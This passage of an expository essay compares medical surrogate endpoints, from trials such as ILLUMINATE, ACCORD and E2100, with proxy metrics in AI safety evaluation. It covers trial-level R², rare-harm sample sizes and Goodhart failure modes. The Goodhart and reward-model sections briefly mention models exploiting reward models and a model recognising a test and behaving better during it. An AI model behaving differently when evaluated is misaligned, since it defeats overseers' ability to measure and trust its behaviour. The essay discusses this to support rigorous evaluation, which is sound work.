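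Torcetrapib mainly raises high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol but also lowers LDL. People with higher HDL tend to have less heart disease. The drug works by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took either atorvastatin, a statin, or atorvastatin with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. The trial ended early because the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

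Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) by 5.4 points, but according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients with a larger rise had a lower death rate than those with a smaller one. That comparison was not randomised, so the rise in blood pressure may still have contributed to the harm. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and among patients on torcetrapib, those whose potassium fell most were more likely to die. The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

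Later evidence suggests that much of the harm in ILLUMINATE probably came from torcetrapib itself and not from its class. *Safety of anacetrapib in patients with or at high risk* (2010) found that anacetrapib, another drug that blocks CETP, had large effects on LDL and HDL cholesterol. The analysis gave 94% confidence that anacetrapib would not raise cardiovascular events by a quarter, as torcetrapib had. In 2017, the REVEAL trial of about 30,000 people found that anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%.

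A surrogate that works for a class of drugs in one group of patients can fail in another. In the AURORA trial, reported in 2009, 2,776 people on dialysis for kidney failure received either the statin rosuvastatin or a placebo. LDL cholesterol fell by 43% on the drug. Yet heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred at a rate of 9.2 per 100 patients a year on the drug and 9.5 on placebo, a difference well within chance. The usual explanation is that many people on dialysis die from disturbed heart rhythms or heart failure, which have causes other than blocked arteries, so lowering cholesterol leaves most of their risk unchanged.

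| Trial | Patients | Drug | Change in LDL | Change in risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4S | Heart disease and raised cholesterol | Simvastatin | −35% | −30% |
| AURORA | On dialysis | Rosuvastatin | −43% | −4%, within chance |
| ILLUMINATE | High cardiovascular risk, already on a statin | Torcetrapib | −25% | +58% |

Fleming and Powers use torcetrapib to warn against "bridging", in which developers rely on a surrogate for one class of drugs because researchers have validated it for another. AURORA suggests that a surrogate needs new evidence even within the same class when the patients die of different causes. Of these trials, AURORA had the largest fall in LDL, but the risk of death barely changed.

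### Blood sugar in diabetes

Doctors who treat type 2 diabetes track glycated haemoglobin, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) cites studies in which each additional percentage point was associated with a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. Guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for some patients, although no adequately large trial had tested whether reaching them prevented heart disease.

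ACCORD randomised 10,251 people with a median HbA1c of 8.1% to an intensive target of below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0% to 7.9%. Doctors could combine any approved drugs to reach the target. A year later the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%. If the relation in the earlier studies had been causal, this gap of 1.1 points should have cut the risk of death by roughly an eighth. Instead, 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 people treated for three and a half years. The intensive treatment ended 17 months early.

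The intensive group got some of the expected benefit. Nonfatal heart attacks occurred in 3.6% of the intensive group and 4.6% of the standard group. But deaths from cardiovascular causes were more common in the intensive group, at 2.6% compared with 1.8%. If the trial had counted only nonfatal heart attacks, it would have looked like a success, even though a heart attack is far closer to what patients care about than a blood test is.

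ACCORD did not establish why more patients died in the intensive group. Low blood sugar was an obvious possible cause, since 3.1% of that group had an episode that needed medical help each year, compared with 1.0% of the standard group. But the doctors who reviewed the deaths judged only one in each group to be probably related to low blood sugar, and exploratory analyses of severe episodes, weight gain and individual drugs did not explain the difference. Fleming and Powers list ACCORD among the trials in which unintended effects of treatment caused the harm, which is plausible but goes further than the trial's evidence.

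Other trials suggest that a reading of 6.4% is not dangerous in itself. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people in which the intensive-treatment group also reached 6.4%. That group's risk of death was 7% lower than the standard group's, a difference that could be due to chance. Its patients had started closer to the target, at 7.2%, and only 2.7% had severe low blood sugar, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD. How doctors lowered the reading, and in which patients, may have mattered more than the level it reached.

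The harm in ACCORD also faded. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found no lasting difference in deaths from all causes, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more likely in the intensive group. Fleming and Powers count glycated haemoglobin as a validated surrogate for a different outcome, long-term damage to small blood vessels, provided the treatment is otherwise safe.

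### Delaying tumour growth

Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. The E2100 trial added it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel in women whose breast cancer had spread. Median progression-free survival was 11.8 months with bevacizumab and 5.9 months without it, according to CancerNetwork. But *Paclitaxel plus bevacizumab versus paclitaxel alone for metastatic breast cancer* (Miller et al., 2007) reports median overall survival of 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that chance could explain. Severe high blood pressure affected 14.8% of the women on bevacizumab and none of the others.

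The FDA approved this use in February 2008 based on E2100 alone, on condition that further trials confirm the benefit. In one of these trials, AVADO, which used a different chemotherapy drug, median progression-free survival was 8.8 months with bevacizumab and 8.0 without. David Miles, who presented AVADO, argued that comparing progression rates over the whole study was fairer to the drug than comparing medians. The FDA still determined that the new trials did not confirm the benefit, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval in November 2011, as The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reports. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for several other cancers.

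In lung cancer, the same drug did prolong life. *Paclitaxel-carboplatin alone or with bevacizumab for non-small-cell lung cancer* reports that adding bevacizumab lengthened median progression-free survival by only 1.7 months, from 4.5 to 6.2, but median survival by two months, from 10.3 to 12.3. Using the ratio of survival gain to progression-free gain in one cancer to predict the survival gain in the other would have given a badly wrong answer.

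Delaying tumour growth can leave survival unchanged for several reasons. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that a change in the surrogate can lead doctors to change the treatment. When a tumour grows, patients usually switch to another drug, which then also affects their survival. The measurement can also mislead. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2017) discusses everolimus, which delayed the progression of advanced breast cancer by 6.5 months without improving survival. If the frailest patients drop out because of side effects, researchers stop counting them before their tumours grow. More of them will drop out of the arm with the more toxic drug, so the patients who remain in that arm will look healthier than the full group would have.

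### Blood pressure and viral load

The evidence for blood pressure is far larger than the single pair of effects from 4S. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee reviewed trials with about 500,000 patients in total, and Fleming and Powers reproduce a graph with one point per trial. Trials with larger falls in systolic blood pressure showed larger reductions in major cardiovascular events, and the relationship was close enough to predict those reductions reliably. Analysts needed so many patients mainly because they checked five classes of drug separately.

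Even so, blood pressure is a better surrogate for some outcomes than for others. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes very well, its effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and its effect on heart failure poorly. Anyone who calls blood pressure a valid surrogate therefore has to specify the outcome.

In HIV the surrogate is viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. A 1997 trial, ACTG 320, tested adding indinavir, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs, to two older drugs in 1,156 people with advanced infection. The three drugs suppressed the virus in many more patients than the two older drugs alone, and fewer patients taking all three developed AIDS or died (6%, compared with 11%). The FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval of HIV drugs. Fleming and Powers are more cautious, rating large and lasting falls in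 viral load as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some treatment settings.

Viral load has an advantage over most surrogates because the virus causes the disease and the drugs act directly on the virus. A drug can still have toxic effects that viral load does not measure, but little of the disease arises independently of the virus.

### Why surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, summed up the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They sorted the failures by how the surrogate, the disease and the drug are connected. Fleming and Powers illustrate the same scheme with later trials.

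**The surrogate is off the causal path.** Pregnant women with HIV who have few CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus attacks, are more likely to infect their babies. A high viral load causes both the low count and the infections. If a doctor raised the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, an immune-stimulating drug, the baby's risk would stay the same. Prostate specific antigen, a protein doctors measure to follow prostate cancer, has a similar weakness because it is only a sign of the tumour, which causes the symptoms and deaths.

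**The disease has paths that bypass the surrogate.** AURORA is probably an example. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, antibody levels ranked two vaccines in the wrong order. One produced more of two leading antibodies but prevented only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the other. The better vaccine contained two further components of the bacterium, and the immune response to these probably made the difference. A surrogate can also hide a benefit. In a trial of interferon for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug cut serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria. The researchers had seriously considered using that ability as the main endpoint, which would have led them to miss the benefit.

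A surrogate on the causal path to the outcome can still mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, restored full blood flow at 60 minutes in 51% of patients, against 37% for the older drug alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients it saved no more lives. After 30 days, 7.43% of patients given reteplase had died, against 7.22% of those given alteplase. When researchers rechecked the earlier data, they found that at 30 minutes reteplase had restored full flow in fewer patients than alteplase, 27% against 39%.

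**The drug has effects besides changing the surrogate.** Fleming and Powers put CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD in this category, along with the Normal Hematocrit trial, which comes close to a textbook case of the surrogate paradox. In that trial, 1,233 people with kidney failure received a standard or a high dose of epoetin, which raises the share of red cells in the blood. Across both arms, each 10-point increase in that share was associated with about a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised the share as intended, but the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher in that arm, partly because the drug made blood clots more likely.

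This scheme is useful as a set of questions to ask before a trial. It is less reliable as an explanation afterwards, because researchers never established the mechanism in CAST, ILLUMINATE or ACCORD. Fleming and Powers accept that we rarely know enough about a disease and a drug to prove a surrogate valid by reasoning alone, and they put more trust in comparisons across many trials.

### The record across many trials

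Reviews that collect trial-level correlations are a better guide to how common surrogate failure is than individual cases, which could be exceptions that people remember because they were dramatic. Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, found 65 such correlations for cancer. About half were below 0.7, and fewer than a quarter were strong. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a field in which candidate surrogates tend to do well at the patient level but much less often at the trial level.

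The correlations are also modest for newer cancer drugs. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. The correlation with the effect on survival was 0.57 for tumour shrinkage and 0.42 for progression-free survival. Squaring these figures shows that tumour shrinkage explained about a third of the variation in survival effects, and progression-free survival about a sixth. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for progression-free survival runs from 0.04 to 0.81. The surrogates may well understate the benefit, since the effects of checkpoint inhibitors on the tumour often appear late.

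Outside cancer, there is often no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) relating a surrogate to a clinical outcome. *Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach et al., 2024) examined 37 surrogates that the FDA accepts for chronic diseases and found no such meta-analysis for 22 of them. Some of those 22 may still be good surrogates.

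*Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported benefits more than 40% larger than trials whose main outcome matters directly to patients. Part of such a gap is expected, because researchers choose surrogates that respond readily to treatment. But a doctor or regulator who reads the larger number as the size of the benefit to patients is making an error.

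### Accelerated approval and context of use

The FDA's accelerated approval, the route that bevacizumab took, lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Full approval requires a validated surrogate or a direct measure of benefit. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association* cites a count in which 55 of 83 US cancer drug approvals from 2009 to 2014 relied on at least one surrogate.

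Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. But the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, in some cases because the drug improved another surrogate, such as progression-free survival, in its confirmatory trial. Some of the 26 drugs without a demonstrated benefit may still help patients, since a trial that measures progression is not designed to show whether patients live longer.

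A US law of December 2022 tightened the conditions for accelerated approval by allowing the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way first, and draft guidance from January 2025 explains what counts as under way. Under separate draft guidance from August 2025, companies running randomised cancer trials should check overall survival for signs of harm even when it is not the main endpoint. CAST and ILLUMINATE support such a check, because only counting deaths revealed the full harm of the drugs they tested.

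The European Medicines Agency has a similar route, conditional marketing authorisation. *Rationale for Surrogate Endpoints and Conditional Marketing Authorization of New Therapies*, a paper on kidney transplants, lists what a good surrogate needs: an understood disease process, biological plausibility, a consistent relation with the outcome, and evidence that treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. The measures of kidney function and immune response it considers do not meet all of these requirements.

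Regulators now tie each surrogate to a context of use, a statement of the purpose and conditions for which the evidence supports it. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* says this statement must name the clinical outcome, the class of intervention and the population. The FDA's public table of accepted surrogates lists each one with a disease, a patient group and a mechanism of drug action. Fleming and Powers add that a surrogate's validity does not carry over to a new drug if the drug's effect on the surrogate's pathway differs in size or duration, if it acts differently on the disease's other pathways, or if it has different side effects.

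A reader can apply these tests only if the trial report identifies its endpoint as a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 checklist, recommends that researchers do this and give the evidence that the surrogate is valid. It describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### What waiting costs

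The argument for surrogates is speed. *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that long trials also delay the treatments that come next, because researchers need the results to learn what to improve. The FDA approved simvastatin in 1991 for lowering cholesterol, three years before 4S showed that it saved lives. In patients like those in 4S, it prevented about 33 deaths per 1,000 people over five and a half years, so some patients would have died if the FDA had insisted on survival data first.

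Doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide on the same reasoning, and in CAST the two drugs caused about 47 extra deaths per 1,000 patients within ten months. A doctor with only the surrogate results for simvastatin and these two drugs could not have told which would save lives.

Trials with surrogate endpoints are smaller and shorter, so they also collect less information about rare or slow harms. Fleming and Powers give the example of natalizumab, which the FDA approved for multiple sclerosis after short trials had shown fewer relapses. Doctors later found that it could cause an often fatal brain infection. To decide whether that risk was worth taking, they needed to know whether natalizumab kept patients from losing the ability to walk, but the trials had been too short to show this.

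## Applying the surrogate criteria to AI evaluations

An intervention on an AI model can supply one point for a trial-level R², as a drug trial does. Researchers run the model with and without the intervention and record the changes in the film-review score and the rate of harmful answers. Each prompt or conversation corresponds to a patient, and a family of similar interventions, such as steering methods that choose among drafts, corresponds to a class of drugs.

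Unlike doctors, AI researchers can try dozens of interventions on copies of one model and compare its responses to the same prompt with and without each intervention. This comparison stops working when the harm depends on how people act, because a user who has acted on one answer can't go back and receive the other.

### Four claims about a proxy

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can release a change to a language-model product without first running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. The outcomes are commercial, such as whether a support agent solves a customer's problem, but the same reasoning applies to a harm rate. People who call an evaluation valid may be making any of four claims.

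| Claim | What researchers compare | Film-review example |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | A grader's score and a person's judgement of the same text | The classifier and human readers agree on which reviews are cheerful |
| Ranking of models | Different models' results on the proxy and on the outcome | Models that write more cheerful reviews give fewer harmful answers |
| Individual level | Proxy and outcome for the same user within one experiment | Once one knows the tone a user received, the intervention makes no further difference to harm |
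| Trial level | Effects of many interventions on the proxy and on the outcome | Interventions that raise cheerfulness more also reduce harmful answers more |

A decision about a new intervention depends on the trial-level claim, which evidence for the other claims does not establish. Agreement on single outputs shows that the classifier measures cheerfulness, but not that cheerfulness is related to harm. A ranking of models compares systems that differ in many ways, including size and training data. Newer models may do better on both measures because their developers improved many things at once, in which case an intervention that improves one measure need not improve the other. Conversely, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can respond usefully to an intervention even when it is a poor label for a model's general abilities.

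Researchers can rarely test the individual-level claim, because the proxy measures a model's outputs while the outcome concerns what users do. Schultzberg proves that even if the claim were true, it would not settle whether the proxy can stand in for the outcome. One example involves four equally common interventions that all affect the outcome only by changing the proxy.

| Intervention | Effect on proxy | Change in outcome per point of proxy | Effect on outcome |
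|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +½ | +1 |
| D | +2 | −½ | −1 |

Prentice's fourth condition holds within every one of these experiments, because the intervention affects the outcome only through the proxy. But if a researcher knows only that a new intervention raised the proxy by 1 point, or by 2, there is still a 50% chance that it made the outcome worse.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose each intervention raises the proxy and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate mechanisms. The effect on the proxy then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, but Prentice's condition fails because, among users with the same proxy value, those who received the intervention still have better outcomes.

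Some researchers do start from individual data, but they need a further assumption to predict the effect of a new intervention. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) study experiments that use language models in place of human participants. On tests of news headlines, the models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a correction learned from human data closed the gap. The correction works for a new experiment only if model and human responses are related in the same way there. Persson and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can verify this for a new intervention without human outcomes.

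### Noise and weak relationships

As in drug trials, researchers have only estimates of each intervention's effects, and independent errors in them make the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg gives the size of this distortion for a large collection of interventions:

observed R² = reliability of proxy effects × reliability of outcome effects × true R²

Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between interventions. In the support-agent example, the true proxy effects have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The outcome effects and their errors each have a variance of 0.09, so their reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a researcher who didn't correct for the errors would discard a useful proxy.

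Researchers can correct for measurement error by subtracting the known error variances before computing R². In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and as much error as real variation in both measurements, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still off by about 0.17 on average. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If researchers grade the same outputs for both cheerfulness and harm, an unusual batch shifts both results together. With an error correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² is 0.98 when the true value is 0.60. Using separate prompts for the two measurements makes correlated errors much less likely.

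Schultzberg then applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested alternative headlines on its readers. Each of 183 interventions replaced one headline with another. The proxy was a language model's rating of how clearly the headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often they clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, with a combined reliability of 0.68, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. To keep the risk of a harmful change below 10%, the rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change still needed a live test.

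That result is weaker evidence against proxies in general than it looks, because clarity was an odd proxy for clicks. A headline that withholds the point may attract more of them. But film reviews are at least as loosely related to harm avoidance as clarity is to clicks, and the Upworthy data show that careful measurement can't make up for such a weak relationship.

### Rare harms

With harm as the outcome, most of the noise is likely to be on the outcome side, because harmful answers are uncommon. Kaur calculates what a test with no harmful answers can show. Suppose the model's harm rate is either p or half of p. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under each:

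likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Here n is the number of prompts. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of ½ means that it halves the odds of the higher rate. To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, the test needs

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)], or roughly −2 ln τ ÷ p

It takes 138 prompts with no harmful responses to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. For 0.1% versus 0.05%, it takes 1,386. If a model gave no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the odds of the 0.1% rate would be multiplied by only 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher one at about 43%.

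The choice of τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, Kaur's rule sets τ at 1/100. That requires 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

All of these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent, but benchmark prompts often are not, because their writers produce many variants of a few templates. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to variants of the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. A better way to study rare harms is to search for them. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would succeed 90% of the time against the more dangerous model and 10% of the time against the safer one. One failed campaign by that team provides about as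 much evidence that a model is the safer one as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would succeed 85% of the time against the safer model too, its failure is much weaker evidence.

Trial-level R² is also harder to estimate when harms are rare. Suppose interventions reduce a harm rate of 1% by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and researchers test 1,000 prompts with each intervention and 1,000 without. The error in each estimated reduction is then about 0.4 points. The reliability of the estimates, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between interventions, is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2. Even with a perfectly measured proxy, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.12. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 16,000 prompts in each condition, or about 160,000 if the harm rate and the reductions were ten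 times smaller.

### When the proxy becomes the target

Optimizing for a surrogate is a milder problem in medicine than in AI. Drug companies choose compounds partly for their effect on a surrogate such as cholesterol, but a patient's body does not search for ways to lower the reading. Training a language model adjusts billions of parameters in whatever direction raises the score, and researchers then select again by keeping the methods that score best. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety benchmarks list "hill-climbing", or repeatedly changing a model to raise its score, among the uses they intend.

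Goodhart's law states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise them.

Regressional failure happens whenever a proxy measures the goal imperfectly. Choosing the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for error, so the winner is usually worse than its score indicates. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the goal still improves, but only by half as much as the score. This result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated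 among the top scores.

In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. Making a model somewhat more cheerful may remove insults and threats. But if researchers push the model until it is cheerful about everything, it may also be cheerful about a user's plan to stop eating.

A proxy fails causally when improving it does not improve harm avoidance, just as raising an immune cell count that is only a sign of infection does not treat the infection. Careful models may be both polite and reluctant to help with crimes, but an intervention that makes a model more polite may not make it more reluctant. Reward models can have the same problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, even though a model can apologise and then give the harmful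 instructions anyway.

Adversarial failure requires someone or something to exploit the measure. A developer might train a model on a benchmark's questions, or a model might recognise a test and behave better during it.

Optimising a proxy does not always reduce what people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example with two good things, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. Someone who starts with 3 of each and maximises only x ends with 4.25 of x and none of y, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting with 2 of each leads to the same result, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Whether maximising x does harm depends on how much y there was to lose. Neth points out that an earlier theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which appeared to show that optimising an incomplete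 proxy eventually does harm, guarantees this only if some neglected feature can fall far enough.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from optimising a proxy grows with the amount of optimisation. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements required, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the large reward model scored it.

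The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For the method that drafts n answers and keeps the best, the true gain followed a simple curve:

true gain = d(α − βd)

The distance d is the square root of how far the model's answers have drifted from its original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with up to 1,000 drafts per answer and correctly predicted the result for 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to earn more reward, gave a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. Regressional failure with normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so either the errors weren't normally distributed or another kind of failure occurred.

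Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked after almost the same amount of drift, which is some evidence that experiments on small models can show where over-optimisation begins. But the two optimisation methods produced drift at very different rates, so an amount that is safe for steering is not safe for training.

Collecting more comparisons improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the human role and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that researchers should let drift increase only in proportion to the logarithm of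 the number of comparisons, since more drift than that risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Neither experiment used human judgements as the true measure, so the exact curves may differ for people.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a much cruder proxy in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for legal citations, legal jargon and long answers, but not for being right. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. The model had started at chance level, so it had little legal skill to lose. Instead, it mostly stopped giving usable answers, and the share of responses containing one fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured responses longer than the experiment's limit allowed, so the limit often cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how much of the fall came from the cutoff and how much from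 a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer.

A rise in one kind of failure is also a warning sign, even if the overall outcome improves. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. A chatbot's overall harm rate could similarly fall while its advice on self-harm got worse, and researchers who recorded only the overall rate would count this as an improvement.

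### Designing a validation study

A study that tests a proxy must first fix the class of interventions, because mixing classes can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Schultzberg constructs two classes in which the proxy predicts nothing, but one class does well on both measures on average and the other does badly on both, so the pooled R² is 0.81. Similarly, if retraining reduces both gloom and harm a lot and prompting hardly changes either, pooling them could make film reviews look like a good proxy even if the reviews don't help distinguish good training methods from bad ones. Researchers also have to choose the class before they see the results, or they can keep redrawing it until the proxy looks good.

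The study should include interventions that did badly on the proxy. If researchers measure harm only where the proxy improved, the corrected R² can come out as 1 when the true value is 0.6. The study should also apply each intervention at several strengths. The curves in Gao and colleagues' work imply that a proxy that is reliable under light pressure can become misleading as the pressure increases, so a result from light steering does not justify training hard on the same score.

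Evaluators then need to measure both the proxy and the harm for every intervention, comparing each result with the same unmodified model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that scoring is sound for concrete kinds of harm and much weaker for those that depend on norms or context, so an outcome such as working malware is a better choice than one such as disrespect. The severity of the harm also matters, but Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks record only a pass or a fail.

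The grader can introduce an error that more prompts won't remove. In one of Schultzberg's examples, an intervention raises the share of good outputs by 2 percentage points, but the grader misses an extra 3 in every 100 good outputs from the changed model, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points. Steering changes a model's style, which could mislead a grader in this way. People have to label samples from both versions of the model to detect the problem.

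The number of interventions matters as much as the number of prompts. With negligible measurement error, an observed R² of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.82 with 20 interventions, and from about 0.51 to 0.68 with 200. Researchers should also hold out some interventions, fit the relationship on the rest and check its predictions on the held-out ones. They need to hold out whole methods, because ten settings of one steering method are nearly one intervention. For the held-out interventions, a plot of actual against predicted effects should follow a line through the origin with a slope of 1.

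### How strong the relationship has to be

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose one of the few numerical thresholds for accepting a surrogate task. They want to measure uplift, or how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do harm compared with ordinary tools such as web search. They suggest using safe tasks in place of dangerous ones if the out-of-sample R² (calculated on cases not used to fit the relationship) is above 0.25. Their appendix instead gives a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06. They have tested neither threshold. Their protocol also compares pairs of tasks, whereas a study of alignment methods would compare interventions.

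Schultzberg limits the risk of a wrong decision instead of setting a minimum R². The team adopts a change on the proxy alone only if the chance that it makes the outcome worse is below a chosen level, such as 10%. The team drops a change if the chance that it helps is below that same level, and tests the rest live. The table compares what different values of R² would allow if effects are normally distributed. The middle column assumes the proxy is measured exactly, and the last column uses the support-agent example with a 10% limit.

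| True R² | Chance that the better of two interventions on the proxy is also better on the outcome | Share of changes the proxy alone can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 58% | almost none |
| 0.25 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 43% |

An R² of 0.25 is thus a modest help to a researcher deciding which of two methods to try next, but almost no help to a company that wants to skip the real test. This fits the principle in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what researchers measured. Before collecting data, researchers should also set any threshold and state whether it applies before or after correcting for noise. The support-agent proxy, for example, has a true R² of 0.6 but would have a measured R² of 0.24, so without the correction it would narrowly fail a cut-off of 0.25.

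### Audits

A proxy that passes can stop working later, and the people who rely on it may not notice, because they no longer measure the outcome for interventions they accept on the proxy alone. Schultzberg simulates a team that considers 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round on, changes with very large proxy gains begin to make the outcome worse, as they would if developers had learned to exploit the score. The team had limited the risk of harm to 10%, but 31% of the changes it accepts are now harmful, or about six per round. Monitoring the changes that still go to a live test detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because those changes have moderate proxy gains, and in that range the relationship between proxy and outcome has hardly changed.

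The solution is to measure the real outcome for a random sample of the accepted changes. When the simulated team audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. Each audit has to be large enough to detect the AI harm in question, which could take many thousands of prompts for a single intervention.

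## Sentiment control tested as a proxy for avoiding toxic text

Several research teams have tried the same steering methods both for making text more positive and for making it less toxic, meaning less hateful, abusive or offensive. Their published results can serve as a rough first version of the validation study that a proxy needs. Toxic text is on the lowest rung of the ladder of harms, so success at avoiding it should be among the easiest to predict from success at sentiment control.

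### How sentiment became a standard test

Ziegler and colleagues, whose experiment introduced the task, connected their work to safety mainly through learning from people, rather than through making text cheerful. They expected safe AI to depend on people and models communicating in ordinary language, for example through debates between models, and they saw training on human choices as a step in that direction. They also trained a second model to score well on a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of comparisons, so even for sentiment the classifier was an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

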